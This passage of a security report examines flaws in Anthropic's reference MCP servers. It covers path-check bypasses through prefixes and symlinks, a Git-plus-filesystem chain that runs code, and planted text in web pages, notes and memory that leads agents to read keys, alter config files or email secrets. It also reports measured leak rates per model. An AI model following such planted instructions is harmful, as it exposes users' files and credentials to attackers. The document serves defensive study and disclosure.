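Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic, which had archived the server on 29 May, replied that the report was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration. No official fix followed. PyPI lists the project as archived, with no new releases expected, and the latest version there dates from 25 April 2025. According to the archive's notice, as reproduced by the directory Glama, none of the servers in the archive will receive security updates.

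Some people fixed the flaw in their own copies. In *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a September 2025 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, the maintainer of one derived server said he had done so and added tests for SQL injection.

Trend Micro's count of copies of the SQLite server is probably wrong. The company wrote that people had copied the server more than 5,000 times, and concluded that the flaw existed inside thousands of agents. But GitHub users copy whole repositories, and this server shared one with all the other reference servers. Radosevich and Halloran reported 2,800 copies of that repository in March 2025, and a listing on MCP Servers' *Sqlite* page showed 5,900 in June. Trend Micro's figure falls between the two, which suggests that it also covers the whole repository. Many of those people probably wanted a different server, or made a copy only to propose a change. Trend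 Micro also wrote that Anthropic had archived all its reference servers, although the filesystem server and several others are still active on GitHub.

Downloads are better evidence that people still use the code. DepScope's *mcp-server-sqlite* page showed 8,890 downloads a week in April 2026, almost a year after Anthropic archived the server. Automated installs inflate this number, as they do for the filesystem server, but someone must have set them up. The same page rated the package "safe to use", gave it full marks for security, listed no known vulnerabilities and didn't mention Trend Micro's report.

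In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* described an SQL injection flaw in the PostgreSQL reference server. The flaw let a caller bypass the server's read-only restriction and run any SQL statement. Anthropic had archived this server too, in July, but people were still downloading it 21,000 times a week. The makers of Zed, a code editor, fixed the flaw in their own version of the server.

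Anthropic should have made a final, corrected release of the SQLite server. It had labelled the server as an example, and nobody can maintain every demonstration forever, but one more release would have taken little work. That release would have reached many users, because the standard configuration entry for this server doesn't specify a version either. A notice on an archived web page reaches only people who go back to read it.

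### How stored text gains trust

The help desk agent trusted the attacker's record partly because it was in the company's own database, with a status that normally meant someone had checked it. Something similar happens whenever one agent reads text that another agent wrote.

When one agent saves an extract from the web, a planted instruction in it can reach a second agent, which is more likely to trust the instruction if the first agent has rewritten it in its own notes. For example, a supplier's page might ask for copies of all invoices to be sent to a certain address, and the notes might list this as a requirement. The filesystem server returns the notes without showing where each sentence came from, and the file sits in the user's folder among documents that the user wrote, so the second agent has good reason to think the requirement is the user's own. Some proposed defences would record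 where text came from, but an ordinary text file has no place for that record.

Memory makes these attacks easier. Many agents save facts about the user and their work for later conversations, and one of the active reference servers is built for this. If an agent saves a planted sentence as one of the user's preferences, the sentence can reappear in conversations unrelated to the original page. If the agent summarises the attacker's text when saving it, a filter that would detect the original may miss the summary.

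Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of these attacks in *MCPXKIT*. Agents often performed file operations without asking the user, but typically needed approval to run code. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a harmless-looking file, such as a project's README, and wait for an agent to act on them in another context. The paper also describes an infection, in which an agent asked to write a new tool models it on a compromised one and copies the harmful part into what looks like its own work.

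Writing a file is closer to running code than those approval rules imply, because other programs act on the contents of certain files. The shell runs the commands in its start-up file, SSH admits anyone whose key is in its authorized keys file, and the host application starts the tool servers listed in its configuration file. An agent that may edit these files without asking can therefore cause code to run later without an approval prompt. Guo, Liu and colleagues include changes to the MCP configuration file among their attacks.

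This weakens Anthropic's position, in its dispute with OX Security, that the user must explicitly permit any change to the configuration file. The permission protects the user only if a person gives it. If the file is inside the allowed directories and the application has no approval prompt, a planted sentence may be enough to make the agent change it. Users can prevent this particular attack by keeping configuration files, start-up files and login keys out of the folders they give to the filesystem server.

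Notes and memory are harder to protect because agents need to write to them. Cleaning up after an attack is also harder. Even if the owner of the recipe page in Halloran's demonstration had deleted the planted text the same afternoon, the copy in the user's database would still have been there for the next search. If an agent had summarised the page in a note, the user would have had to find and correct that note too.

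## The filesystem server's directory limit and how it failed

Keeping login keys and start-up files out of the filesystem server's folders only helps if the server can't access files outside those folders. Until July 2025, two bugs in its code could give it that access.

The server is supposed to refuse any call whose path lies outside its allowed directories. A function named `validatePath` checks each path. In the version that Beber examined, it first worked out the full path, resolving any `..`, which stands for the folder above. It then compared the result with the allowed directories. If the path passed, the function followed any symbolic links and compared again. A symbolic link is an entry on the disk that points to another path, so opening the link opens whatever is at that path.

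This plan was sound, and it blocked the oldest attack, which uses `..` in a path to get outside a folder. But both comparisons used the same faulty test, and the code for links had a second fault.

### A neighbouring folder with a longer name

The first flaw is CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The comparison looked only at how the path began:

```
allowed = "/private/tmp/allow_dir"

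inside(path):
    return path begins with allowed
```

Beber set up the server to allow only this folder, then asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. That folder is next to the allowed one, but its path starts with the same characters, so the server returned its contents. The server also has a tool that lists its allowed directories, and Claude used it when asked, so Beber did not have to guess the allowed folder's name.

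The correct test also requires a separator after the folder's name:

```
inside(path):
    return path equals allowed
        or path begins with allowed + "/"
```

The flaw exposed only files and folders whose names began with the name of an allowed folder. The two folders in the tutorial's entry would rarely have had such matches. Work folders are more likely to have them, because people often name an old or private copy after the original. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on a security blog, gives the example of a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` and unknowingly includes `/mnt/finance/data-archived`.

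### A link that led outside

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was more serious because it could expose the whole disk. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
check(path):
    if not inside(path): refuse
    try:
        target = follow links in path
        if not inside(target): raise an error
        return target
    on any error:
        parent = follow links in the folder holding path
        if not inside(parent): refuse
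        return path
```

The last four lines were meant to handle new files. A file that does not exist yet has no real location to look up, so the lookup fails and the code checks the folder that will hold the file. But the code treated every error this way, including the one it had just raised because a link pointed outside the allowed folders. It then checked the folder containing the link and, because that folder was allowed, approved the call.

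Beber combined the two flaws. He created a folder named `allow_dir_evil` next to the allowed one and put a link in it to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may act as an administrator. Claude read the file through the link. It later compared the folder with the server's list of allowed directories and remarked that there might be a security vulnerability. A link inside the allowed directory would also have worked, so the second flaw did not depend on the first.

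The demonstration relied on a second user with few permissions to create the link, and on Claude running on behalf of a privileged user. Ordinary accounts normally can't read `/etc/sudoers`, so the attack on that file would have failed on a typical laptop. The attacker could still have reached everything the laptop's owner can open.

Someone also has to put the link in place. An attacker who is not on the machine could do this through a synced folder, as Eve (2026) notes in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, a report on a different file server. The attacker could then plant text telling the model to open the link. Beber typed his requests into the chat himself, so he showed that the server would carry out such a call but did not test how often a model would make one.

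### What a correct check does

A correct check finds the real location first and makes one decision at the end, with no second chance after a refusal:

```
check(path):
    if path exists:
        target = follow links in path
    else if path is a broken link:
        refuse
    else:
        parent = follow links in the folder holding path
        target = parent + "/" + name of the new file
    if inside(target): return target
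    refuse
```

Broken links are easy to overlook. If a link points to a file that does not exist yet, looking up its real location fails just as it does for an ordinary new file. A program that then writes to the link may create the missing file wherever the link points.

The official Python kit for building tool servers now includes a check called `safe_join`, described in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*. It works out the real locations of the base folder and the requested file, then tests whether the folder contains the file. Developers of Python servers no longer need to write this check themselves. The filesystem server runs on Node.js and has its own code for it.

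Even a correct check holds only at the moment it runs. The documentation for `safe_join` warns that someone could replace a folder with a link after the check but before the program opens the file. Where other programs may be changing the same files, it recommends opening files in a mode that refuses links, or using the operating system's confinement features.

According to Miggo's analysis of the patch, *CVE-2025-53110*, the filesystem server's tools for writing and editing files had a weakness of this kind, which Anthropic addressed along with the faulty comparison. The server now creates a new file only if nothing with that name exists, not even a link. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary copy and renames it over the original. If an attacker has meanwhile put a link in the original's place, the renaming replaces the link instead of following it.

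### From writing a file to running code

The filesystem server has no tool for running programs, but Beber used it to start one by writing a file. The file was a launch agent, which tells macOS to start a program when the user logs in. He made a link to a new file in the folder where macOS looks for launch agents and had Claude write the contents through the link. At the next login, macOS opened the Calculator, a harmless substitute for the program a real attacker would choose.

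The new program runs with the permissions of whoever logs in. Beber lists scheduled tasks and system libraries as other files an attacker could alter. If the server runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, the attacker could take over the whole system.

An approval prompt might not have helped much. The model's request contains the link's path, which appears to be in an allowed folder, so even a user who read the prompt carefully could have approved the call. The program would then have started at a later login, perhaps days after the conversation.

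### From report to patch

Beber sent Anthropic the report on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged it on 1 May and released the patch on 1 July. The public catalogue entries appeared the next day.

In the meantime, someone else found the first flaw during a quick review of the public source code and described it in the Embrace The Red post. Anthropic was already tracking the flaw when this person reported it on 1 June. Since two people found the same mistake within about two months, an attacker could have found it too, though neither account mentions a real attack.

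#### Scores and version numbers

NVD's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the US government's entry for the first flaw, lists only GitHub's severity score of 7.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also lists 7.3 for the second flaw, but Beber rated it 8.4 in a 2 July post that Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, reproduces.

Beber's ranking makes more sense than GitHub's, since one flaw exposed certain neighbouring folders and the other exposed the whole disk. GitHub gave both flaws the same score because it rated them identically on every component. It also assumed an attack over the network that needs only passive involvement from the user, which fits planted text better than it fits Beber's demonstration.

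The version numbers are more confusing, partly because the project had switched from ordinary numbers to dates. NVD and OSV list the corrected versions as 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01, while Beber and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) put the older series' limit at 0.6.3. The project's own advisory on the first flaw, *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025), lists 0.6.3 as patched but recommends upgrading to 0.6.4.

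That advisory also lists the affected versions as those before 2025.3.28. Someone running 2025.3.28 could conclude that they were safe, even though that version number is a date two days before Beber reported the flaws. All the sources list 2025.7.1 as containing the fix, so users of that version or a newer one could ignore the discrepancies.

### Roots, a limit that nothing enforces

Allowed directories can come from the host application as well as from the configuration entry. The application can send the server a list of folders, which MCP calls roots. For example, a code editor might send the folder of the currently open project so that the user does not have to edit a configuration file for each project. The filesystem server's manual, in the copy cited earlier from AgentSUMO, recommends this method and notes that the application can update the allowed directories as it runs. The server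 may therefore allow different folders from those the user originally typed.

Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), the current text, calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and says the protocol does not make servers stay within them. It only recommends, with the word "SHOULD", that servers respect the boundaries and check paths against them. The earlier specification of November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) presented roots as defining where a server could operate.

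The filesystem server uses roots as its allowed directories, but it enforces them with the same path check. If an application had sent `allow_dir` as a root to a server that used the 2025 comparison, the neighbouring folder would have been just as exposed.

The filesystem server's manual recommends roots, but the protocol's specification of 28 July 2026 marks them as deprecated. New software should not adopt them, although they will remain in the specification for at least another twelve months. The proposal behind the change, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, explains that few applications support roots and that their meaning is vague because servers need not respect them. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers whose servers depend on roots to plan a broader review and migration.

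The specification suggests several replacements, including the server's configuration and the arguments of tool calls. The model fills in the arguments of a tool call, so planted text could influence them, and a limit the model can set for itself gives little protection. The start-up configuration is a safer place for the list, as long as the configuration file is outside the folders the server can write to.

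### Later faults, and the trouble with Windows

Problems continued after the 2025 patch. In September 2026 Eve, a self-described automated security researcher, compared several file servers and found that the reference server checks the real location of every entry when it searches nested folders. Eve put the server's downloads at the time at about 2.8 million a month.

Less than two months later, the developer blog rulestack (2026) mentioned a new advisory for the filesystem server in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its --repository*. It called the fault a regression, meaning that a later change had broken something that used to work. Regressions complicate the usual advice to install the newest version, because users who stayed on an earlier, sound release would have avoided the fault.

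AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026) lists four Windows-only path problems that had no merged fix in November 2026. Two stop the server from working with valid paths, and the other two affect security. The company advises Windows users not to treat the server's path check as a hard security boundary. It sells add-ons for agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying any.

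The faults that only block valid paths can also weaken security. A user whose chosen folder is wrongly blocked may allow a larger one that works, which gives the model access to more files than the task requires.

Path checks are hard to write because the program and the operating system may interpret the same name differently. Cybernews' *Hackers can overwrite sensitive files on macOS using a filename trick* reports a 2026 warning from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University about this problem in several developer tools. Apple's file system treats "ß" and "ss" as the same in a file name, but the tools treated them as different. A tool that blocked one spelling could still allow access to the same file through the other.

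The warning was mainly about lists of forbidden files. The filesystem server lists permitted folders instead, so an unfamiliar spelling is more likely to make it wrongly refuse access than to cause a leak. That is a good reason to prefer lists of what is permitted, but the two flaws Beber found show that such a list can still fail.

### When the limit is part of the program

Both of the flaws Beber found were of known types. The Embrace The Red post calls the first a "classic" type of vulnerability, and its author, who once worked on file systems at Microsoft, writes that file system security is hard to get right. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that the reference Git server also failed to check paths properly. A survey of 21,097 servers looked for the same coding errors elsewhere.

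The path check was the filesystem server's only limit, so when it failed, nothing else stopped the call. It failed the same way on every machine running an affected version. Even a careful user who had allowed only one small folder was exposed to the link flaw.

Running the filesystem server in a container can add a second limit. A container is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the folders that someone has connected to it. If the user connects only `allow_dir`, the server cannot reach the neighbouring folder, and a link to `/etc/sudoers` leads to the container's own copy, if there is one. The user can also make a folder read-only, which the server's list of allowed directories cannot do.

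Container software has bugs too, but an attacker would need to exploit one flaw in the server and another in the container. The container doesn't protect the files inside `allow_dir`. If planted text causes the model to send a request for those files, the server can still read them, and can change them unless the folder is read-only.

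## The Git server and the filesystem server used together

Neither the reference Git server nor the filesystem server has a tool for running programs. In 2025 researchers at Cyata, a company that sells controls for AI agents, used the two together to run a program. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* traces the attack to missing checks in the Git server and an ordinary feature of Git.

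Git records successive versions of a project's files. It keeps this history and its settings for the project in a hidden folder named `.git`. A folder that contains a `.git` folder is a repository. To record a change, a developer stages the changed files, which marks them for the next version, and then commits them, which stores that version. The Git server has tools for staging and committing files, viewing the history and comparing versions. The user can name one repository with the `--repository` setting in the configuration entry, which should limit the server to that repository.

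### What the Git server failed to check

Until December 2025, the Git server did not enforce that setting. Each tool call contains a repository path, and the server opened whatever path it received without comparing it with the configured one (CVE-2025-68145). The filesystem server did check paths, but its check was faulty. The Git server's problem was publicly known at some point, because sparesparrow proposed a fix on GitHub for an open complaint about it, in *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access*.

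The tool for creating repositories, `git_init`, worked in any folder the server could reach (CVE-2025-68143). The server's other tools worked only on repositories, so running `git_init` in a folder let them work there too. In Cyata's example, the model could run `git_init` in the folder that holds a user's SSH keys, then read the keys through the tools for history and comparison. The keys would then be in the model's context, though the attacker would need another tool to send them out. An attacker could also remove a file from its usual place by committing it on a separate branch (a parallel line of versions) and switching back to a branch without it. Git would keep a copy in its history, but programs that look for the file in its folder would not find it.

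The comparison tool had a different fault (CVE-2025-68144). It takes the name of a version and passes it to Git. Git treats a word that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the result to a file. A caller who supplied this option instead of a name could overwrite any file the user could change, usually leaving it empty, because a comparison that finds no differences produces no text. The tool for switching branches passed its argument to Git in the same way. As in SQL injection, the program treated untrusted input as an instruction. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the repaired server rejects any argument that begins with a hyphen and checks that any other argument names a real version.

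The December repairs checked the path of the repository but not the paths of the files to be staged, so `git_add`, the staging tool, still accepted a path containing `..` that led out of the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) attributes this to a function in GitPython, a library the server uses, that did not check such paths. GitLab warns that a later commit and push could leak the file by uploading it to another computer. The model could also have read the file without a push, because the server has a tool that shows staged changes.

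Another gap lasted until October 2026. Git allows `.git` to be a text file that points to a history stored elsewhere. rulestack describes how a folder inside the permitted repository could contain such a file and so let tool calls read and change a repository outside it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026) explains that the path check added in December 2025 follows symbolic links before it compares locations. But the operating system treats a `.git` file as ordinary text, not as a symbolic link, and only Git follows it. A check that would be correct for the filesystem server can therefore still fail for the Git server.

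### How the two servers ran a program

A Git repository's settings can define a filter, which is a command that Git runs on files when someone stages them. Developers use filters to clean up or convert files. Anyone who can change the settings can choose a command for Git to run when they or someone else stages a file.

A Git repository's settings are stored in an ordinary text file, so the filesystem server can change them. Cyata's attack created a repository in a folder where the filesystem server was allowed to write, changed the repository's settings through that server, and then staged a file through the Git server. Staging the file made Git run the attacker's script with the user's permissions.

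The researchers first tried hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as just before a commit. Git runs a hook only if the file is marked as executable, and the filesystem server could not set that mark. Filters do not need the mark, so the server could help an attacker run code even though it could not create executable files.

A user who reviewed each server separately could reasonably have accepted both permissions. Writing text files in a project folder does not run any commands by itself. Staging files runs only the commands named in the repository's settings, which the user normally wrote. The two permissions become dangerous when they apply to the same folder. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata calling the pair a "toxic combination".

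Git is a confused deputy here, like Hardy's compiler. It applies the settings as if someone with authority over the project had chosen them. The filesystem server writes them with the permissions of the user's account, so Git cannot detect that they came from a stranger's README.

The flaws alone let an attacker read and delete files, but running code also required a tool that could write files. The claim by Cyata's chief executive to The Hacker News that the flaws work "out of the box" is therefore fair only for reading and deleting. Cyata says most coding set-ups had a tool that could write files, either the filesystem server or the editor's own file tools, though some of these ways of writing files are now more restricted. It doesn't say how often planted text got a model to complete the whole sequence. The attack took half a dozen tool calls, so an application with approval prompts would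 have given the user several chances to stop it. TechRadar reported in January 2026 that there was no evidence that attackers had used the flaws.

#### What remains after the repairs

The maintainers removed `git_init`, so an attacker can no longer use the Git server to create a repository in a convenient folder. But many users will have created the same conditions themselves by giving both servers access to one project. In *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145*, security researcher Trovato recommends checking, among other things, whether the filesystem server can write to a repository's settings.

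The filesystem server's list of allowed directories doesn't help much with this, because allowing a project folder also allows the `.git` folder inside it. The user can instead run the filesystem server in a container where the project is writable but its `.git` folder is read-only, and run the Git server separately.

Coding agents with their own Git tools have had similar flaws. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop Git program for people who work with coding assistants, in which just viewing a file's changes could run an attacker's command. The developers had blocked several settings that can start programs but missed one, although a comment in their code described the gap. GitLab's researchers found the same type of flaw in several widely used coding agents, and observe that each tends to block only the route used in its last incident.

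Cloning, the usual way to download a repository, does not copy the original's settings file. An attacker therefore has to deliver the settings another way, such as through a model with a file-writing tool.

### Leaks that need no flaw at all

The Git attack exploited missing checks, but tools that all work correctly can also do harm when used together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how such tools can leak private data. Such a leak needs one tool that takes in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. In the paper's example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference. Text planted in one post leads the model to read a configuration file containing the user's API keys and email it to the attacker.

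To find out how common such tools are, the researchers collected 1,360 servers from three public directories, choosing only those that start with a single `npx` command or `uvx`, its counterpart for Python programs. A language model assigned roles to the servers' 12,230 tools based on their descriptions, and three people checked its answers. This left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had an AI code editor, Cursor, call each candidate, using planted marker data where possible, to check whether the tool did what its description implied. They confirmed 1,062 tools on 370 servers.

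| Role | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The paper's more detailed breakdown of the servers adds up to 368 instead of 370, but this makes no practical difference. Only two servers could carry out a complete leak alone, so someone who inspected servers one at a time would approve nearly all of them. But a user with just three ordinary servers, such as those for web pages, files and email, can have every part needed for a leak.

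These roles do not cover the Git attack. Zhao and colleagues would class the filesystem server's `read_file` as a tool for reading private data, but Cyata's attack used the server to write and did not need to send anything out. Zhao and colleagues leave file writing and command execution to future work. A complete list of dangerous combinations would have to include what other programs, such as Git, do with the files that a tool writes.

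#### From possible chains to real attacks

Multiplying the three server counts gives about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each role, but this number is a poor measure of danger. A chain matters only if somebody has connected all the servers in it, and directory listings don't show which servers people use together. The model must also read the attacker's text and follow it, and the application must allow the calls.

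The counts may also be too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that the researchers had difficulty obtaining, and others did not run reliably, so some of the 4,604 unconfirmed candidates may still be usable in an attack.

Zhao and colleagues tried ten chains built from popular tools, nine of them paired at random across servers. They report that nine of the ten chains leaked data in at least one of ten attempts, though only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain of the official web-fetching server, the filesystem server and a Gmail server leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The chain that never leaked data had to pass work plans to a tool for naming music collections. They conclude that a model is easier to lead from one tool to the next when the tools are related.

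They also ran the fetch, filesystem and Gmail chain with different models in five applications. DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in 75 attempts each. GPT-5's result is weak evidence that it is safe, because planted instructions in *INFUSE* succeeded against it about a quarter of the time. The application can also matter. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only 3 of 60 in the other four applications.

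In all these tests, the application ran tool calls without asking for approval. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users allow every action automatically. The tests are therefore realistic for a sizeable minority of users. They do not show how many attacks would succeed against the rest, or whether anyone has used such an attack outside a laboratory.

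### When the fixes came

Cyata sent its first report to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic classed it as merely informative the next day. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The last fix for the three flaws Cyata found came in December, almost six months after the first report. The filesystem server's path flaws had taken about half as long to fix.

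Published accounts differ on which version contains which repair. The official advisories resolve most of the confusion:

| Flaw | First fixed version | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories created anywhere (CVE-2025-68143) | 2025.9.25 | 17 December 2025 |
| Arguments passed unchecked to Git (CVE-2025-68144) | 2025.12.18 | 17 December 2025 |
| Repository limit not enforced (CVE-2025-68145) | 2025.12.18 | 17 December 2025 |
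| Outside files staged (CVE-2026-27735) | 2026.1.14 | 25 February 2026 |
| Nested `.git` file | 2026.10.28 | 28 October 2026 |

OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) lists version 2025.9.25 as the one that removed `git_init`, but the advisory did not appear until 17 December. For almost three months, users could install the fix but had no public warning that they needed it.

For the other two flaws Cyata reported, the notices of 17 December gave the fixed version as 2025.12.17. INCIBE advised users to install it "when it is released", and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gave the same number. The later OSV entry gives 2025.12.18 instead, and its list of affected releases ends at 2025.11.25, with no 2025.12.17. The maintainers evidently published the release a day late and numbered it with the new date.

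MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the official record for the staging flaw, appeared six weeks after the date in the version number of the fix. When Cyata's findings became public on 20 January, the usual advice was to install version 2025.12.18 or later. Version 2025.12.18 itself still had the staging flaw, which nobody had announced yet.

### Old copies and pinned versions

The Git server's standard configuration entry starts the server through `uvx` and, like the filesystem server's, doesn't specify a version. Astral, which makes `uvx`, says it uses the newest release the first time, then reuses the cached copy until the user requests another version or clears or refreshes the cache. Someone who first started the Git server in early December 2025 could still be running a copy that ignores the repository limit.

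Trovato found several other ways to end up with an old version. If the user has installed the server separately with Astral's tools, `uvx` runs that copy, and clearing the store doesn't update it. The server has no option to display its version. In January 2026 the official Docker image, a ready-made container, still held version 0.6.2 from about June 2025. The container could have limited the damage, but the example in its documentation connected the user's whole home folder to it.

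Users can avoid this uncertainty by pinning the server, or writing an exact version into the configuration entry. Every machine then runs the same release, which a company can test first. Pinning also keeps out later releases that are malicious or that reintroduce an old fault, as a release of the filesystem server did. It may not pin the libraries the server depends on, such as GitPython.

A pinned server no longer gets security fixes automatically. The Git server needed four security releases between September 2025 and October 2026, so a user who had pinned it before then would have had to change the entry four times to get them all. The user can instead set the entry to request the latest version every time, but this makes the server slower to start.

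The standard entry combines the drawbacks of both methods. A new machine receives the newest release, tested or not, while a machine that has run the server before may keep an old one indefinitely. Two colleagues with identical configuration files can therefore be running servers with different flaws. A company that follows security advisories should pin the version and update it deliberately. Someone who will never look at the configuration file again is probably safer requesting the latest version each time, since the old versions have known flaws and a malicious release is only a possibility.

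## When a server cannot tell which agent is calling

A fully updated server can still do harm if it accepts calls from the wrong agent. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that a user authorises only once and that then carry out calls from any program that can reach them. The paper calls this caller identity confusion. An attacker can exploit it without stealing a password, because the server already holds a valid login and uses it for every caller.

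Developers build servers this way because it is easier to have the user log in once and store the result on the server than to check the user's identity on every request. The agent can then work without interrupting the user. On an ordinary website, the browser identifies the user with each request, so the site can check every one. A tool server receives its requests from a model instead, and Huang and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on the model to pass on the user's identity.

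### Two agents and one server

Suppose a tool server on a company's office network can read and change documents in the company's cloud storage. A manager set it up for a reporting assistant. The chatbot that answers visitors' questions on the company's website can also reach the server, although nobody intended it to.

Whether the chatbot can read the company's documents depends on how the developer wrote the server. Huang and colleagues found three patterns, shown here in simplified form:

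```
no check:
    run the call

one check, reused for everyone:
    if nobody has logged in yet: ask for a login
    run the call

a check for each caller:
    caller = owner of the credential sent with this call
    if caller may not do this: refuse
    run the call
```

A server that doesn't check callers works for the chatbot as soon as it starts, using the storage login the operator put in its settings. A server that checks once and reuses the result for every caller refuses the chatbot until somebody logs in. If the manager logs in to get a report, a website visitor who persuades the chatbot to request a contract a minute later will receive it. A server that checks each caller still refuses the chatbot after the manager logs in, because the chatbot has no credential of its own.

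The storage service cannot detect the mix-up because every request arrives with the manager's valid login. Its logs will show the manager opening the contract. Huang and colleagues found real servers that log in to Slack or Amazon's cloud with powerful credentials at start-up and use that login for every later call.

### What the survey of 6,137 servers measured

Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript to find out how common the problem is. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives and follows it to any sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command. It looks for an authorisation check along the way. When the code did not show whether a check applied to the present caller or only looked up the result of an earlier login, the researchers ran the server on their own machines, called the tool and recorded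 whether the call succeeded.

They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Adding up the paper's figures for each type of server gives these totals:

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks that rely on the server's memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The totals add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one problem. The paper calls the single reused check the more prevalent pattern, yet only 242 servers clearly have it. Some of the 1,639 probably depend on an earlier login too, but the paper doesn't count them separately. The 46.4% therefore measures weak authorisation in general.

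Developer tools are no worse than average, although the paper also singles them out as particularly concerning because 52% of them are insecure. That figure comes from a breakdown that covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers, and on the same basis about 53% of all the servers are insecure. Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either, since 43 of the 66 servers in the breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure.

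In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Two of these flaws were already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the developers of a third project had released a fix. The other five were still in private disclosure. This rate, about 9%, is much lower than 46.4% because the review counted only severe flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The lower figure is probably more useful to someone choosing a popular server.

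### Private processes and open ports

Failing to check who is calling matters only if an untrusted program can reach the server. Other programs normally cannot send calls to a filesystem server that Claude Desktop has started. A check would also stop very little, because a malicious program running under the user's account could open the same files itself or start its own copy of the server. *Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's current rules on the subject, accordingly says that such servers should not use its login procedure and should take any credentials they need from their environment, meaning the settings they receive at start-up.

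The 46.4% figure counts private and exposed servers together. The filesystem server checks paths but not callers, so it would presumably count as insecure under the survey's criteria even when it runs as the protocol recommends. In the live tests, the researchers called both local and remote servers through a proxy, a program that relays messages. A successful call shows that a server would accept a stranger's request, but it doesn't show whether a stranger could reach the server.

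Local servers do not always stay private, though. Someone can share one with colleagues by putting a proxy in front of it, and anyone who can reach the proxy can then call the server's tools. *Exposed by Design* traces the wider problem to the history of MCP. The protocol began with local servers, where the operating system restricted access. Network connections came later, and the developer kits did not require a login by default. The database Redis and the search engine Elasticsearch once had similar defaults, and their users later had to secure a great many installations.

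A private server may also serve several agents if one host application runs them all. Their calls arrive through the same channel, so the server cannot tell which agent made each call. The application has to keep the agents apart, or the operating system can do so by giving them separate accounts, as Windows does for some agents.

### Why one study found OAuth on 8% of servers and another on 95%

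On the open internet, a server has to check its callers itself. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 remote servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports that 95% of servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth. Both figures can be correct because the two studies selected their servers in nearly opposite ways.

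*Exposed by Design* gathered addresses from eleven sources, tried to open an MCP connection to each, and tested only the servers that accepted. This excluded servers that answered with an authentication error, and therefore many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. The 34 tested servers that did use OAuth presumably let anyone connect and asked for a login later.

Sohail tried 179 addresses, 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts tool servers, and 29 from the official MCP registry. Only 76 of the servers were reachable. The 95% is 53 of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery, and the other three had connection failures. Smithery puts a single login gateway in front of every server it hosts, so those 53 login requirements reflect one company's decision. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, 10 required a login, 7 were open and 3 had connection failures.

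Sohail's own data shows how much the selection matters. Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 (83%) required a login. If we keep only those that accepted a connection from a stranger, as *Exposed by Design* did, seven remain, and none of them required a login.

The two studies may also have taken their measurements at different times. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, more than a year before the other study, but cites a 2026 version of the scanner, so the year may be a mistake.

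A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Only one of the four scans in *Exposed by Design* counted servers that required no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The paper sometimes calls the 91.8% of servers without OAuth "unauthenticated", which overstates the problem, though it also reports that some fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

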